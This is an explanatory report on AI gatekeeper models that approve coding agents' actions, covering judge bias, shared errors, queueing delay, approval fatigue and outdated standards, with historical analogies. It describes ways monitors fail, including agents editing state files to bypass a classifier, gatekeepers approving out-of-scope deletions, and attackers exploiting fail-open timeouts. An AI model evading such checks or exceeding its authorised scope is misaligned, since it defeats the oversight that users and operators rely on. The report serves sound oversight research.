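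Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, seem to disagree. They had ten newer models rate sets of story elements on a scale from 1 to 7. Without labels, the apparent self-preference vanished once they controlled for the quality of the sets and the strictness of the judges, and left out two judges that barely distinguished good sets from bad. The label "your own selection" raised ratings by 0.43 points relative to the label "another language model", whether or not it was true, and developers lose nothing by leaving such labels out. The increase is about 7% of the scale's range, compared with 5% or less in the experiment by Khullar and colleagues, so the disagreement is mainly about what counts as a small effect.

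The bias depends much more on where the action appears in the conversation than on any label, so copying the action into a new conversation and asking for the verdict there is an easy partial remedy. This takes some extra computation because the servers can't reuse their work on the agent's own conversation. Auto mode and Auto-review already run the gatekeeper separately from the agent, so they should avoid the worst of the bias, provided that the gatekeeper receives the agent's commands as material to review and not as its own earlier replies.

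A direct test of fresh sessions gave a weaker result. Song (2026), in *Cross-Context Review*, had Claude Opus 4.6 look for 150 errors planted in 30 pieces of code and text. He scored each review by F1, which combines precision and recall. Reviews in a fresh session scored 28.6%, and a single review in the original session scored 27.1%, a difference that could easily be chance. A second review in the original session was clearly worse, at 21.7%. The experiment was small, and Song had to discard one run because he couldn't verify its records. Claude also hadn't made the errors itself, and bias is weakest on others' mistakes, so this test may understate the benefit of a fresh session.

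### Making the same mistakes

Giving a gatekeeper a fresh context does not remove the errors it shares with the model it checks. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) measured how often two models chose the same wrong answer on multiple-choice questions they both got wrong. On Helm, a Stanford leaderboard with 71 models, they did so 60% of the time, compared with 33% for random guessing. On a Hugging Face leaderboard with 349 models, the figure was 42%, compared with 13% for guessing. Models from the same company chose the same wrong answer more often, as did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies.

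Kim and colleagues then used some of the models as judges without giving them the correct answers. A judge marks a wrong answer as right if it would have given the same answer, so the judges overrated weaker models, especially related ones.

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, found much the same with a measure that allows for accuracy. Two unrelated models that are each right 90% of the time will both be right or both be wrong on 82% of questions by luck alone. The basic form of the measure is

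κ = (observed agreement − agreement expected by luck) / (1 − agreement expected by luck),

so if the two models in fact coincide on 91% of questions, κ is 0.5. The full version also uses the models' probabilities and counts two different wrong answers as a disagreement. All nine judges in the experiment gave higher scores to models that were more similar to them, even after the researchers controlled for the models' accuracy. Qwen2.5-72B, for instance, marked 71% of its small relative Qwen2.5-7B's answers as correct and 67% of Llama-3.1-70B's, although Llama was the more accurate of the two.

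Goel and colleagues found that, among 130 models, the more capable ones made more similar mistakes. If that trend continues, gatekeepers will become less independent of proposers as both improve. The researchers caution that their results are correlational and come from multiple-choice questions, which are very different from deciding whether an agent may delete a folder.

Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, use a formula that shows how much such correlations could matter. Suppose the proposer gets a share a of some set of decisions wrong, the gatekeeper would get a share g of the same decisions wrong, and ρ is the correlation between their errors. The share that both get wrong is

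ag + ρ√[a(1 − a)g(1 − g)].

Dividing this by a gives the gatekeeper's miss rate on the proposer's own errors. If a and g are both 10% and the errors are independent, the miss rate is 10%. If ρ is 0.36, the miss rate is 42%. A developer who tested this gatekeeper on unrelated errors would measure a miss rate of 10% and have no warning that it misses 42% of the proposer's errors.

Gorbett and colleagues used probes to read models' internal activity as the models judged true and false claims. The errors had an average correlation of 0.36 for pairs of models from the same family and 0.26 for pairs from different families. Neither model in a pair had written the claims, and the researchers think that errors may correlate more when one model judges another's work.

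### Would a different model be a better gatekeeper?

In the invented example, lowering ρ from 0.36 to 0.26 cuts the miss rate from 42% to 33%. But if the unrelated gatekeeper had an error rate of 15% instead of 10%, it would miss 43% of the proposer's errors, and the gain would disappear. Gorbett and colleagues observed something similar. With one kind of probe, pairs from the same family both accepted 9.8% of false claims, and mixed pairs accepted 8.9%. With another kind, the mixed pairs did slightly worse. Rates for individual pairs ranged from 0.5% to 29%, so choosing a gatekeeper by its family is a poor substitute for measuring its performance.

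Skill also mattered in *Cross-Model LLM Code Review* (Xiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026). Claude Opus 4.7 and OpenAI's Codex with GPT-5.5 each wrote programs for 116 competition problems, then reviewed both sets. The reviewer saw the draft as a submitted solution, couldn't run it, and returned either the same program or a corrected one. The table gives the share of programs that passed the tests.

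| Author of the draft | No review | Reviewed by Claude | Reviewed by Codex |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude | 91.4% | 91.4% | 82.8% |
| Codex | 71.6% | 89.7% | 84.5% |

Codex had failed 33 problems. It repaired 21 of these programs when it reviewed its own work, and Claude repaired 26. A model can therefore catch many of its own mistakes, though some of the repairs may just come from luck on a second attempt. Claude had failed only 10 problems, and each model repaired 3 of them, but Codex also broke 13 of Claude's working programs. These reviewers rewrote code rather than just approving or refusing it, but a gatekeeper with the same weakness would block working programs.

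A different model notices somewhat different things. *When Does a Second Model Help?* (Song, 2026) reports a later experiment with the same planted errors. What separate Claude sessions detected overlapped by 52%, compared with 37% to 46% between Claude and models from other companies. GPT-5.4's reviews were about as good overall as Claude's fresh-session reviews, while a cheap model from another company offered no advantage.

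Blind spots can also come from a gap in ability. *Cheap Verifiers, Large Blind Spots* (2026) points out that a strong proposer's remaining errors are subtle, so a weak gatekeeper will miss many of them even if the two models have nothing in common. Using a human gatekeeper doesn't guarantee independence either. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) cites Knight and Leveson's classic finding that separate teams of programmers make correlated mistakes, and argues that the independence of any reviewer, human or machine, has to be measured.

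### Evidence from code reviews in use

*AI-to-AI Code Reviews of GitHub Pull Requests* (Selvanayagam and Ghaleb, 2026) collected 248,641 pull requests that one AI product had written and the same or another AI product had reviewed. A product reviewed its own work in 208,145 of them, and a different product did the review in 45,269 (some had both). Four products did enough of both kinds of review to compare. Copilot, Devin and Amazon Q left 58% to 65% more comments per pull request on their own code than on other products' code, and Codex left about the same number on both. If models simply approved their own work, one might expect them to comment less on it.

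This is weak evidence against crude rubber-stamping. The difference came mostly from a minority of pull requests with very many comments, and the two groups could differ in size, language and type of project. One product may also run several models, and two products may run the same one. Above all, nobody knows which pull requests contained bugs, so Selvanayagam and Ghaleb acknowledge that they can't tell whether the reviewers missed the same faults as the code's authors.

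OpenAI has better evidence, because in Codex one model both writes and reviews the code. Trębacz and colleagues report that the reviewer commented on 36% of the pull requests written entirely by Codex. Of these comments, 46% led to code changes, compared with 53% of comments on code written by people. The reviewer is therefore still useful on its own model's code. But these figures cover only the comments it made, so they don't count problems it missed because it shares the writer's blind spots.

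Another of their tests comes closer to measuring missed bugs. They took problems that an earlier reviewer model had raised and people had confirmed, and checked how many the current reviewer found. It found fewer of them in Codex's code than in human code, and its performance on Codex's code fell faster when the researchers cut its thinking budget. The cause could be shared error, or Codex's bugs could be harder to see. The test also leaves out any bug that the earlier reviewer missed, which would include those that OpenAI's models all tend to miss. Trębacz and colleagues conclude that oversight has not meaningfully weakened, but concede that they have no clean, direct measurement.

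It would be better to test a gatekeeper on its proposer's own errors, as *Partially Correlated Verifier Cascades in LLM Harnesses* (2026) recommends, because a gatekeeper can be excellent at catching random or synthetic errors and poor at catching those its proposer tends to make. Somebody other than the gatekeeper has to find these errors, through failed tests, incident reports or users' complaints. Anthropic tested auto mode on real overeager actions, which are errors of this kind, and on synthetic data leaks. Auto mode missed about three times as large a share of the overeager actions as of the leaks. Shared blind spots may explain part of that gap, though overeager actions are probably also harder to judge than leaks.

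## Delay and inattentive approval

Even a gatekeeper with no blind spots needs time to review each proposal. If proposals arrive faster than it can review them, either the proposers wait or the gatekeeper reviews each one less carefully. Waiting does harm only when it delays good proposals, while less careful review lets more bad ones through. An operator can reduce both problems by paying for more review capacity.

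### How waiting time grows

An approver who can decide 100 proposals an hour can still fall behind when an average of 90 arrive, because proposals come in bunches and some take longer to judge than others. Each bunch creates a queue, which only spare capacity can clear. With so little spare capacity, part of one bunch is still waiting when the next arrives.

The simplest model in queueing theory assumes that proposals arrive at random, on average λ an hour, and that one gatekeeper decides them one at a time, on average μ an hour, with review times that also vary at random. The gatekeeper is then busy for a share ρ = λ/μ of the time. In the long run, the chance that exactly n proposals are in the system, including the one under review, is (1 − ρ)ρⁿ, which makes the average number ρ/(1 − ρ). The average number also equals the arrival rate multiplied by the average time each proposal spends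 in the system. Dividing by λ gives that time:

W = 1 / (μ − λ),

or one divided by the difference between capacity and arrivals. For a gatekeeper that can make 100 decisions an hour, the results are:

| Arrivals per hour | Average number in the system | Average time from arrival to verdict |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 1 | 1.2 minutes |
| 90 | 9 | 6 minutes |
| 95 | 19 | 12 minutes |
| 99 | 99 | 1 hour |

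The review takes 36 seconds on average in every row, and the rest is waiting. At 110 arrivals an hour, the average never stabilizes because the queue grows by about 10 proposals every hour. Real queues don't follow the formula exactly. The wait would be half as long if every review took exactly 36 seconds, and longer if a few reviews were very slow. But the wait always rises steeply as arrivals approach capacity.

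The formula also shows why a busy gatekeeper has an incentive to skim. If 99 proposals arrive each hour, a reviewer that cuts its time on each one from 36 seconds to 32.4 can decide 111 an hour instead of 100, and the average time to a verdict drops from an hour to about five minutes.

Skimming can be the right choice. Suppose delay costs a proposer $60 an hour, so reading a proposal 55 minutes faster saves $55. Let H be the loss from approving a harmful proposal. If 1 proposal in 1,000 is harmful and faster reading raises the miss rate by one percentage point, the added loss averages H/100,000 per proposal. Faster reading is then worthwhile unless H exceeds $5.5 million, although adding a second reviewer would usually be better. In practice, a reviewer under pressure will probably skim more than this calculation justifies, because proposers complain about the wait, while nobody notices the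 lost attention until something goes wrong.

### Censors who fell behind the press

The cardinals in charge of the Roman Index began work in the early 1570s and did not finish their first list until 1596, according to Fragnito (2013), in *La censura ecclesiastica romana e la cultura dei « semplici »*. In the meantime the Inquisition issued piecemeal bans, some of which contradicted the 1564 list that was still in force. When the new Index appeared, its vague wording prompted many anxious questions from the officials who had to apply it, and answering them created more work.

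Those officials seized large numbers of Italian literary works. They burned some and stored most of the rest in the Inquisition's archives, suspended *donec corrigantur*, "until they are corrected". Many were never corrected. Rome repeatedly announced a list of the cuts required in literary works but never published one, and censors prepared expurgated editions of very few, including Boccaccio's *Decameron*. The others were never finally condemned, but they disappeared from sale until the eighteenth century, so the delay had much the same effect on readers as a refusal.

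Rome rationed its censors' time by discouraging them from working on literature, which it considered superfluous, and they worked instead on books that professionals were asking for. This priority had some justification, since a lawyer may lose more without his reference books than a reader without a romance. But if urgent work keeps arriving, the books at the back of the queue never get a decision. Fragnito argues that the controls as a whole fell hardest on ordinary people who could read only Italian, while scholars often found ways around them.

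Spain's list of banned books grew until inspectors could hardly use it. The University of Notre Dame's *Introduction to Inquisition Censorship documents* traces the Spanish Index from 72 pages in 1559 to more than a thousand in 1632. Inquisitors were supposed to check the books they found at printers, at booksellers, in private libraries and on ships, but according to the essay, they probably did not regularly leaf through the Index. Each edition was also out of date as soon as it appeared, so the Inquisition posted edicts against new books between editions, and some inquisitors wrote additions into their copies by hand. By the eighteenth century the censors could no longer fit every banned title into one volume, and the 1790 edition had only 305 pages.

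Gatekeeper models have an advantage over human inspectors here. Auto mode's classifier has dozens of default block rules and can reread them all for every command, which a human inspector would not do.

### The drug lag

The longest argument about the harm from delayed approval has been over American drug regulation. After Kelsey refused to approve thalidomide, Congress required companies to prove that new drugs worked. In the following years, many drugs reached patients in Britain well before they reached patients in the United States, a delay that critics called the drug lag.

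Peltzman (1973), in *An Evaluation of Consumer Protection Legislation*, estimated the cost of the 1962 law. He used the pattern of earlier years to predict how many new drugs would have appeared without it, and found that fewer than half that many did. About 16 a year came onto the market from 1963 to 1970, compared with about 40 a year in the decade before the law. He weighed the value of the missing drugs against the money patients no longer wasted on useless ones. He judged this saving to be small because, even without the law, doctors soon stopped prescribing drugs that did not work. He concluded that, on balance, the law hurt buyers about as much as a 5% to 10% tax on their drug purchases.

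Some of the fall in new drugs would have happened without the 1962 law. The number had begun to drop before then, and it dropped in other countries too. *Estimating the Effects of Regulation on Innovation* (Grabowski, Vernon and Thomas, 1978) compared the United States with Britain, whose rules were looser. The number of new drugs per dollar of research fell in both countries, but about twice as far in the United States. This suggests that the law caused part of the fall, though less than a simple before-and-after comparison implies.

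Peltzman's way of valuing drugs is also open to question. He inferred a drug's worth from how much of it doctors prescribed, but Congress had acted partly because it doubted that doctors could tell which drugs worked. If they could not, some of the drugs the law kept off the market were no loss. It is also hard to estimate from a few years of sales figures how many rare disasters the law prevented. His estimate is therefore best read as evidence that the delay was expensive, not as a reliable measure of the amount.

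Much of the drug lag came from the years companies needed to run the trials the law required. Hiring more FDA reviewers could shorten only the wait after a company applied. Reviews became much faster after 1992, when Congress let the FDA charge companies fees to pay for more reviewers, and the agency agreed in return to decide most applications within 12 months, or within six for the most important drugs.

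Carpenter, Zucker and Avorn (2008), in *Drug-Review Deadlines and Safety Problems*, found that approvals clustered in the last two months before a review deadline. Drugs approved in those two months had about 5.5 times the odds of later being withdrawn for safety reasons, compared with drugs approved at other times. The obvious explanation is that reviewers who ran short of time settled their remaining doubts in the company's favour.

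The hurry may not be the whole explanation. Difficult applications take longest, and those drugs might turn out badly no matter when the agency decides. Few drugs are withdrawn, so the figure of 5.5 is very uncertain, and FDA officials disputed the data behind it. A fuller analysis by Carpenter and colleagues in 2012, *The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion*, again found more safety problems among drugs approved just before a deadline, and some evidence that the deadlines had cut short the final stage of discussion. The hurry probably did some harm.

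The faster reviews may still have done more good than harm. Philipson, Berndt and colleagues (2008), in *Cost-Benefit Analysis of the FDA*, estimated that earlier access to drugs under the 1992 law saved 140,000 to 310,000 years of life, while drugs that later proved unsafe caused the loss of at most 56,000. However, the law funded extra reviewers as well as setting deadlines. With deadlines alone, the existing reviewers would have had to skim far more.

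### Clicking "approve"

The user of a coding agent faces the reviewer's problem on a smaller scale. Vorwerck (2026), in *Running auto mode in production*, a set of customer stories published by Anthropic, describes human review as the bottleneck once sessions last for hours or run in parallel. An engineer at Nuro, a self-driving company, usually has three or four sessions open at once. He started one agent at 10 p.m., and it worked until 5 a.m. If it had stopped to ask for permission at 10:05, it would have waited until he woke up. The queue formula doesn't cover this case because it assumes the approver is always available.

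People who stay at the screen may stop reading the prompts. Claude Code users accepted 93% of permission prompts according to Anthropic's figures from March 2026, and 97% according to those from August. These rates alone are weak evidence of inattention, because most commands are harmless and an attentive user would approve nearly all of them. Anthropic points out that the same users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents before starting work, but a user can reject a plan because he wants the job done differently, not because he sees a danger. A better test is to show people a command they clearly ought to refuse.

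Anthropic paid for such a test and published it in August 2026. A research vendor recruited 1,053 professional testers, who knew they were in an evaluated coding study but were not told which behaviour it measured. They worked in an environment built for the study. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt was replaced with a clearly dangerous command, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. None of these commands ran. Auto mode's classifier then judged the same commands.

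The testers refused 143 of the 1,053 commands, or 13.6%, and the classifier blocked 937, or 89%. The published figures also show how far the two agreed:

| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 |

The testers refused about 15% of the commands that the classifier blocked, but only about 5% of those it let through. The dangerous commands that the classifier missed were apparently harder for people to spot too. Asking these testers to confirm everything the classifier had approved would therefore have stopped only six additional dangerous commands.

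Early in a session, testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands. After 50 or more prompts they refused about 5%, while the classifier's rate did not change with session length. This looks like approval fatigue, the habit of clicking through after too many requests, though some of the fall could be because people who got through 50 prompts were faster and less careful from the start. Even the early refusal rate was very low, with testers approving about five out of six clearly dangerous commands before they had much time to get tired.

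The testers were not protecting their own code, however. A programmer protecting their own database has more reason to read the prompt than somebody paid to finish an exercise, and a tester may assume that nothing in a test environment matters. Knowing that they were being evaluated could have made the testers more careful, but if so it did not help much. The company that ran the study sells the product that performed better. It also chose clearly dangerous commands, which suits a classifier whose known weakness is judging what a user has authorised. The study counted only dangerous commands that were approved, so it can't show how many safe commands the testers or the classifier would have blocked.

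These limits make the exact gap unreliable, but are unlikely to explain a gap of 75 percentage points. Earlier research on attention supports the same conclusion. In *Rare items often missed in visual searches* (Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner, 2005), people looked for target objects in cluttered images. They missed 7% of the targets when half the images contained one, and 30% when only 1 image in 100 did. Dangerous commands are probably rarer than that, so a user gets very little practice at refusing.

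None of this shows that a classifier is better than a person who carefully reads each command. Anthropic still recommends that users review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves. One engineer at the software company Gusto leaves auto mode whenever a session touches production infrastructure and checks every call by hand.

A gatekeeper model might make such attention easier to sustain by removing the routine prompts. OpenAI reports that Codex sessions with Auto-review stop for human approval roughly 200 times less often than under manual approval. If the model passes along mostly doubtful cases, a larger share of the prompts people see will be dangerous, which should help them notice the danger. Nobody seems to have tested whether people then read more carefully. They might instead assume that the model has already caught anything serious.

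### Cost, latency and outages

A gatekeeper model doesn't get tired, but careful review still costs money. Anthropic counts the classifier's calls towards Enterprise and API customers' usage, unless its servers review the action as part of the agent's own request. In August it stopped charging customers on its other paid plans for these calls. This is good for users, but Anthropic now pays for careful review on those plans and saves money if the review gets cheaper.

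Auto mode has two stages, and it examines most actions less closely because only those that the first stage flags get any reasoning. Human reviewers under pressure also skim most cases, but they seldom know how this affects their error rates. Anthropic measured both stages before release, so it could choose where to save effort in a way that a tired user can't.

If a check takes two seconds and an agent needs 900 of them overnight, the agent spends half an hour waiting. That delay hardly matters when the user is asleep, but it annoys a user who is watching, and OpenAI warns that people will bypass a slow check. The operator can lower λ by sending the gatekeeper fewer cases, which doesn't affect the quality of review. OpenAI suggests letting the agent write to a named scratch folder or run one specific test command without review, but warns against exemptions as broad as all Python commands.

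Running more copies of the model shortens a queue only if there are spare computers to run them on. Anthropic's servers sometimes reach capacity for all users at once. Claude Code then retries a failed request up to ten times, with longer and longer pauses, before it reports an error. Anthropic tracks this capacity separately for each model, so a classifier that runs on a different model from the agent can be overloaded while the agent works normally. An overloaded classifier can delay thousands of sessions at once.

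If no verdict arrives, the operator must decide whether the action runs. The 1938 drug law allowed a drug to be sold if the regulator gave no verdict, while Claude Code's auto mode blocks the action. When Anthropic's servers review the actions, Claude Code can also end the agent's turn after ten responses in a row without a verdict. During an outage, the agent can still read files and make most project edits, which need no verdict, but it can't run most other commands. An overnight job may be over by morning with little done.

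Failing closed looks worse than failing open when judged by average error rates. If 0.5% of checks returned no verdict, failing closed would more than double auto mode's original false-block rate, from 0.4% to 0.9%. Failing open would raise the original miss rate only from 17% to 17.4%.

But these figures assume that verdicts go missing at random. If the gatekeeper failed open, an attacker would look for commands that make it time out or return an unreadable verdict, and those commands would all run. The miss rate on the attacker's commands could approach 100%. This is a strong reason to fail closed wherever attacks are possible. An attacker could still use the same trick to stop an agent from working, but a stalled agent does much less harm than a stolen password.

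A user who is present during a classifier outage can switch to manual approval to keep working. The work then depends on the kind of approval clicks that Anthropic's study measured, so it makes sense to postpone anything dangerous until the classifier is back.

### A product that waits for its gatekeeper

Gatekeeper models can also delay a whole product. CyberScoop's *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (2026) quotes a November 30 essay by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive. Amodei wrote that the company had paused the general release of new frontier models (its most capable ones) and pushed back some launches because its misuse classifiers were "not yet at the standard that we believe more capable models require".

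A classifier can check a chat answer almost at once, so no queue formed. The problem was the classifier's miss rate, which matters more as the model it checks improves. If a new model's worst answers could do ten times as much harm, the classifier has to miss a tenth as many of them to keep the expected harm the same. Anthropic could have made the classifier stricter, but it would then have refused more harmless questions.

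The pause also affects people with harmless questions. The classifiers that Anthropic introduced in January refused about 1 harmless query in 2,000, whereas keeping a model unreleased in effect refuses every query the public would have sent it. People can still use older models, which reduces their loss, but the loss grows as the gap between the old and new models widens.

Amodei sees drawbacks to delay. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he rejects a halt to AI development, partly because people would lose its benefits and partly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first. Anthropic put off the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks, mainly to protect the model from theft and to improve its alignment. Amodei called six weeks a very substantial delay, since the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. CyberScoop's report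 conflates this training delay with the release pause, but Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, distinguishes the two.

The release pause has no fixed end date and is to last until the classifiers improve. The research on drug deadlines suggests that this is wise, because a date would give Anthropic's engineers a reason to settle their last doubts in favour of release. But the company also decides for itself when the classifiers are good enough, and its investors will not wait indefinitely. Lotz notes that it had gone public less than two weeks before the essay appeared. If Anthropic published the miss rate it requires before a launch, outsiders could later tell whether the classifiers had improved or the company had lowered its standard.

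## Standards that stop fitting the work

A standard can also become wrong because the work it judges changes while the standard stays the same. This fault is called ossification, and it differs from strictness. Suppose engineers write a rule that has a gatekeeper model approve every edit to a program's settings file, because edits do nothing until somebody restarts the program. The company later makes its servers load the file automatically. An edit can now take down a live service in seconds, so the rule is too lenient.

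Resetting the approval threshold B/(B + H) doesn't fix this. Suppose H, the loss from approving a harmful action, is nine times B, the loss from blocking a good one, so the gatekeeper should approve any action less than 10% likely to do harm. When its developers collected their data, one kind of command was harmful 20% of the time and another 2% of the time. Those rates have since swapped. The gatekeeper still blocks the first kind, which is now safe enough to approve, and approves the second, which is now too risky. A threshold above 20% would approve both, and one below 2% would block both. No threshold separates them correctly, because the gatekeeper ranks them in the wrong order.

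### Why old standards last

An official who relaxes a rule will have to answer for the next bad approval, while one who applies the old rule can cite it as a defense. Hardly anyone asks either of them about good work that never appeared. Following precedent is also easier. Looking up the office's last decision takes minutes, but working out whether the reasons for it still hold may take months, and an honest answer may embarrass everyone who enforced the rule.

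The third cause is lack of evidence. A bad approval produces an accident or a complaint, but a refused drug or command produces no results to examine. If the gatekeeper in the example refuses every command of the first kind, no results will show that the harm rate has fallen to 2%. But its mistaken approvals of the second kind will do damage that somebody may trace back to it. Outdated leniency therefore tends to be noticed eventually, at least where the victims know whom to blame, while outdated strictness can last for generations.

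### The ban on a moving earth

In February 1616 the Roman Inquisition asked its theologians to judge two propositions: that the sun stands still and that the earth moves. Five days later they called both "absurd and false in philosophy". The process took fifteen days, according to INTERS's *What does the Decree on Copernicanism Say?* (2016), and ended on 5 March with a decree from the Congregation of the Index, the cardinals who kept the list of banned books.

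The decree banned a friar's letter defending the new astronomy, along with all other books that taught the same theory, and suspended Nicolaus Copernicus's own book pending corrections, which followed in 1620. Kelly (2026) explains in *Galileo’s Three Repudiations of Copernicanism* that the corrections were light and mostly turned statements about the earth's motion into hypotheses. Astronomers could still calculate with the theory if they didn't assert that it was true. Galileo's *Dialogue* was added to the banned books in 1634, after his trial.

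Most astronomers of the day agreed with the theologians in rejecting a moving earth, as History for Atheists' *Did the Pope Apologise to Galileo?* (2025) points out. In 1651 the Jesuit Giovanni Battista Riccioli compared the competing systems at length and still favoured one in which the sun circles a motionless earth. But by the end of the century most scientists had accepted Johannes Kepler's version of the sun-centred system, with its elliptical orbits. Isaac Newton's theory of gravitation supported it in 1687, and in 1729 James Bradley reported a small yearly shift in the apparent positions of the stars, caused by the earth's motion.

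Meanwhile the ban suppressed some of the evidence against itself. In 1688 the philosopher Gottfried Leibniz wrote that a Jesuit scholar had publicly conceded that a better hypothesis than Copernicus's would be very hard to find, and that only the ban kept the scholar from openly accepting it. A censor who wanted to know what Catholic astronomers believed would have heard from few supporters of Copernicus, partly because Rome had forbidden them to speak. The evidence still accumulated because people in other countries kept publishing.

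Rome revised the rule in 1757. The Congregation had asked the Jesuit Pietro Lazzari for advice, and he reported at length on how astronomers had changed their minds. The 1758 edition of the Index dropped the general ban but still listed five books by name, including those of Copernicus, Kepler and Galileo. Finocchiaro (2005), in *Retrying Galileo, 1633–1992*, suggests that the Church kept the five on the list to avoid casting doubt on its old decisions. Lazzari had argued that the ban had been right in 1616 but no longer was, and removing the books might have implied that they had never deserved it.

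Sixty-two years later, Rome's chief book censor was still enforcing the old rule. Giuseppe Settele, a priest who taught astronomy at the city's university, was publishing his lectures as a textbook. In January 1820 the censor, Filippo Anfossi, Master of the Sacred Palace, refused to license the second volume because it treated the earth's motion as a fact. By then this was ordinary astronomy even inside the Inquisition, whose prosecutor recalled defending the same thesis in a student debate at the Jesuit college.

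Settele appealed to Pope Pius VII, who let Anfossi know in May that he wanted the book approved. Anfossi replied that his conscience would not allow it. But he told the Inquisition's legal adviser that he would accept publication if others handled it and nobody asked for his signature. He seems to have objected to signing the approval at least as much as to the book itself. Maurizio Olivieri, the Inquisition official who wrote up the case, observed that Anfossi's predecessors had referred hard cases to the Inquisition, which spared them personal responsibility.

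Anfossi, the chief censor of Rome, insisted that he judged by scripture and the Church's tradition, and that astronomers' theories contained too many errors to guide him. In August the Inquisition overruled him. The Holy Office's *Decree of Approval for the Work "Elements of Astronomy" by Giuseppe Settele* allowed the book to assert the earth's motion as Catholic authors then did, and asked for notes explaining that later observations had removed the old difficulties. Anfossi licensed some sections, then took them back and erased his licence. He published his objections in a fifteen-page booklet without a date, a printer's name or a licence to print. The pope had another official license Settele's volume, which appeared on 2 January 1821.

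Casanovas (1989), in *Giuseppe Settele and the final annulment of the decree of 1616*, notes that nobody would have objected if Settele had written "supposing" the earth moves, and that a senior palace official urged him to do something of the kind. That must have been the sensible choice for most authors. An outdated rule lasts longer when obeying it takes only a word or two, because only a stubborn author will force the approver to reconsider.

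In 1822 Anfossi refused an extract from the same book, and on 11 September the Inquisition ruled that the Master of the Sacred Palace must stop refusing works on this ground. Galileo's writings nevertheless stayed on the Index until 1835. Finocchiaro shows from the Inquisition's papers that the 1822 ruling expressly put off a decision about the five named books. Pope Gregory XVI decided in 1833 to leave them out without comment, and the 1835 edition was the first to do so, 219 years after the decree and more than a century after Bradley's discovery. As late as 1829, clergy in Warsaw refused to hold a service for a new statue of Copernicus because his book was still on the list. Some sources date the removal of Galileo's writings too early. Gale's *Catholic Church Reverses Ban on Galileo’s Writings* (2022) gives the day of the 1822 ruling, INTERS also gives 1822, and Bridwell Library's *Galileo,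 Dialogo* gives 1824.

### Nurse practitioners

Rules on who may do what in medicine can become outdated in the same way. Nurse practitioners are nurses with advanced training who diagnose patients and prescribe drugs. The first American training programme opened in 1965, and many states came to require each practitioner to work under a written agreement with a doctor. This was a natural precaution when the profession was untried, but it is harder to justify for a nurse with twenty years of experience in a town where no doctor will sign.

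A state that bars nurse practitioners from practicing independently has no record of how safely they would do so, so the evidence has come from exceptions. For *Primary Care Outcomes in Patients Treated by Nurse Practitioners or Physicians* (2000), Mundinger, Kane and colleagues randomly assigned 1,316 patients to nurse practitioners or doctors with the same authority, and found the two groups in similar health six months later. Another exception came in 2020, when several states suspended their supervision rules during the pandemic. Massachusetts made the change permanent in January 2021 for practitioners with two years of supervised experience.

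Removing the rule everywhere could be a mistake too. Chan and Chen (2022), in *The Productivity of Professions*, studied emergency departments for American veterans, where nurse practitioners could work without supervision. Patients who saw a nurse practitioner stayed longer on average and had about 20% more preventable hospital admissions than those who saw a doctor. So the old rule may fit emergency medicine better than routine care. Doctors also have a financial interest in keeping it, and it is hard for outsiders to tell whether a rule survives through inertia or regulatory capture.

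### What can go out of date in a gatekeeper model

A gatekeeper model's training data, written policy or test set can go out of date. The model learns what ordinary work looks like from data collected up to a certain date, so it may treat a cloud service that opened later as an unknown destination. Replacing the underlying model, as Anthropic has done with auto mode's classifier, updates this knowledge but not the policy. The policy is usually plain text that somebody can edit in minutes once they notice it is out of date.

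The test set gets less attention but may do more to preserve an old standard, because it determines which changes count as improvements. Suppose a developer rewrites the policy to allow deleting disposable databases. If the test cases still label those deletions as harmful, a gatekeeper that correctly approves them will score worse than one that blocks them, and the developer may abandon the new policy.

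Tests can go out of date within months. *Benchmarks as Software* (2026) describes an audit of Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks for agents, in which 28 of the 89 tasks in version 2.0 needed revision for version 2.1. Language models that audited the tasks agreed poorly about which ones had drifted (κ of 0.21 to 0.41). Some tasks had drifted so far that the reference solution no longer worked, and running the reference solutions catches every such case. Tests of permission have no equivalent check, because a label such as "the user did not authorise this" produces no error when it goes out of date.

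A gatekeeper's design assumptions can also stop fitting the work. Auto mode approves most edits inside the project folder without consulting the classifier, which makes sense if dangerous actions go through the command line. Ji and colleagues stress-tested it on AmPermBench, a benchmark whose tasks cover cancelling jobs, restarting services, and cleaning up branches and leftover files. Of the 253 actions that changed something, 36.8% never reached the classifier. Auto mode did worst on leftover files, where it missed 92.9% of unauthorised actions. When the command an agent expected was missing, the agent edited the files that recorded the system's state, which achieved the same result but bypassed the classifier.

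### Rules that nobody had stated

Both auto mode and OpenAI's Auto-review check whether the user authorised an action. The answer is clear when the user names a branch to delete, but often unclear when he tells an agent to clean up whatever belongs to a range of tickets, a kind of job people increasingly give to agents. *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) measured the consequences of this ambiguity.

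Claude Code, Codex and Qwen Code (a coding agent from Alibaba's Qwen team) attempted the AmPermBench tasks, and each action that went to a gatekeeper was recorded with the verdict. Each task had a reference answer listing the targets the agent was allowed to change. When the user named the target, almost no request led to an out-of-scope proposal. When the user gave only a range of tickets and didn't write "my", 31% of requests led to one with Claude Code, 31% with Qwen Code and 75% with Codex.

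The gatekeepers approved most of these out-of-scope proposals: 13 of 24 in Claude Code (54%), 28 of 35 in Qwen Code (80%) and 78 of 84 in Codex (93%). They also refused 37%, 31% and 10% of the acceptable actions, respectively. Codex and Qwen Code refused a smaller share of the out-of-scope actions than of the acceptable ones, but the difference was not statistically significant in any of the three products. On these tasks, a refusal was almost no indication of whether an action was in scope.

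The main reason is that 132 of the 143 out-of-scope actions broke rules that appeared neither in the request nor in any tool output. In one task, the user asked the agent to delete stale experiment files for certain tickets. The reference answer allowed the agent to delete only the user's own files, but the user hadn't mentioned ownership in the request. The agent proposed deleting a colleague's files, and the gatekeeper approved.

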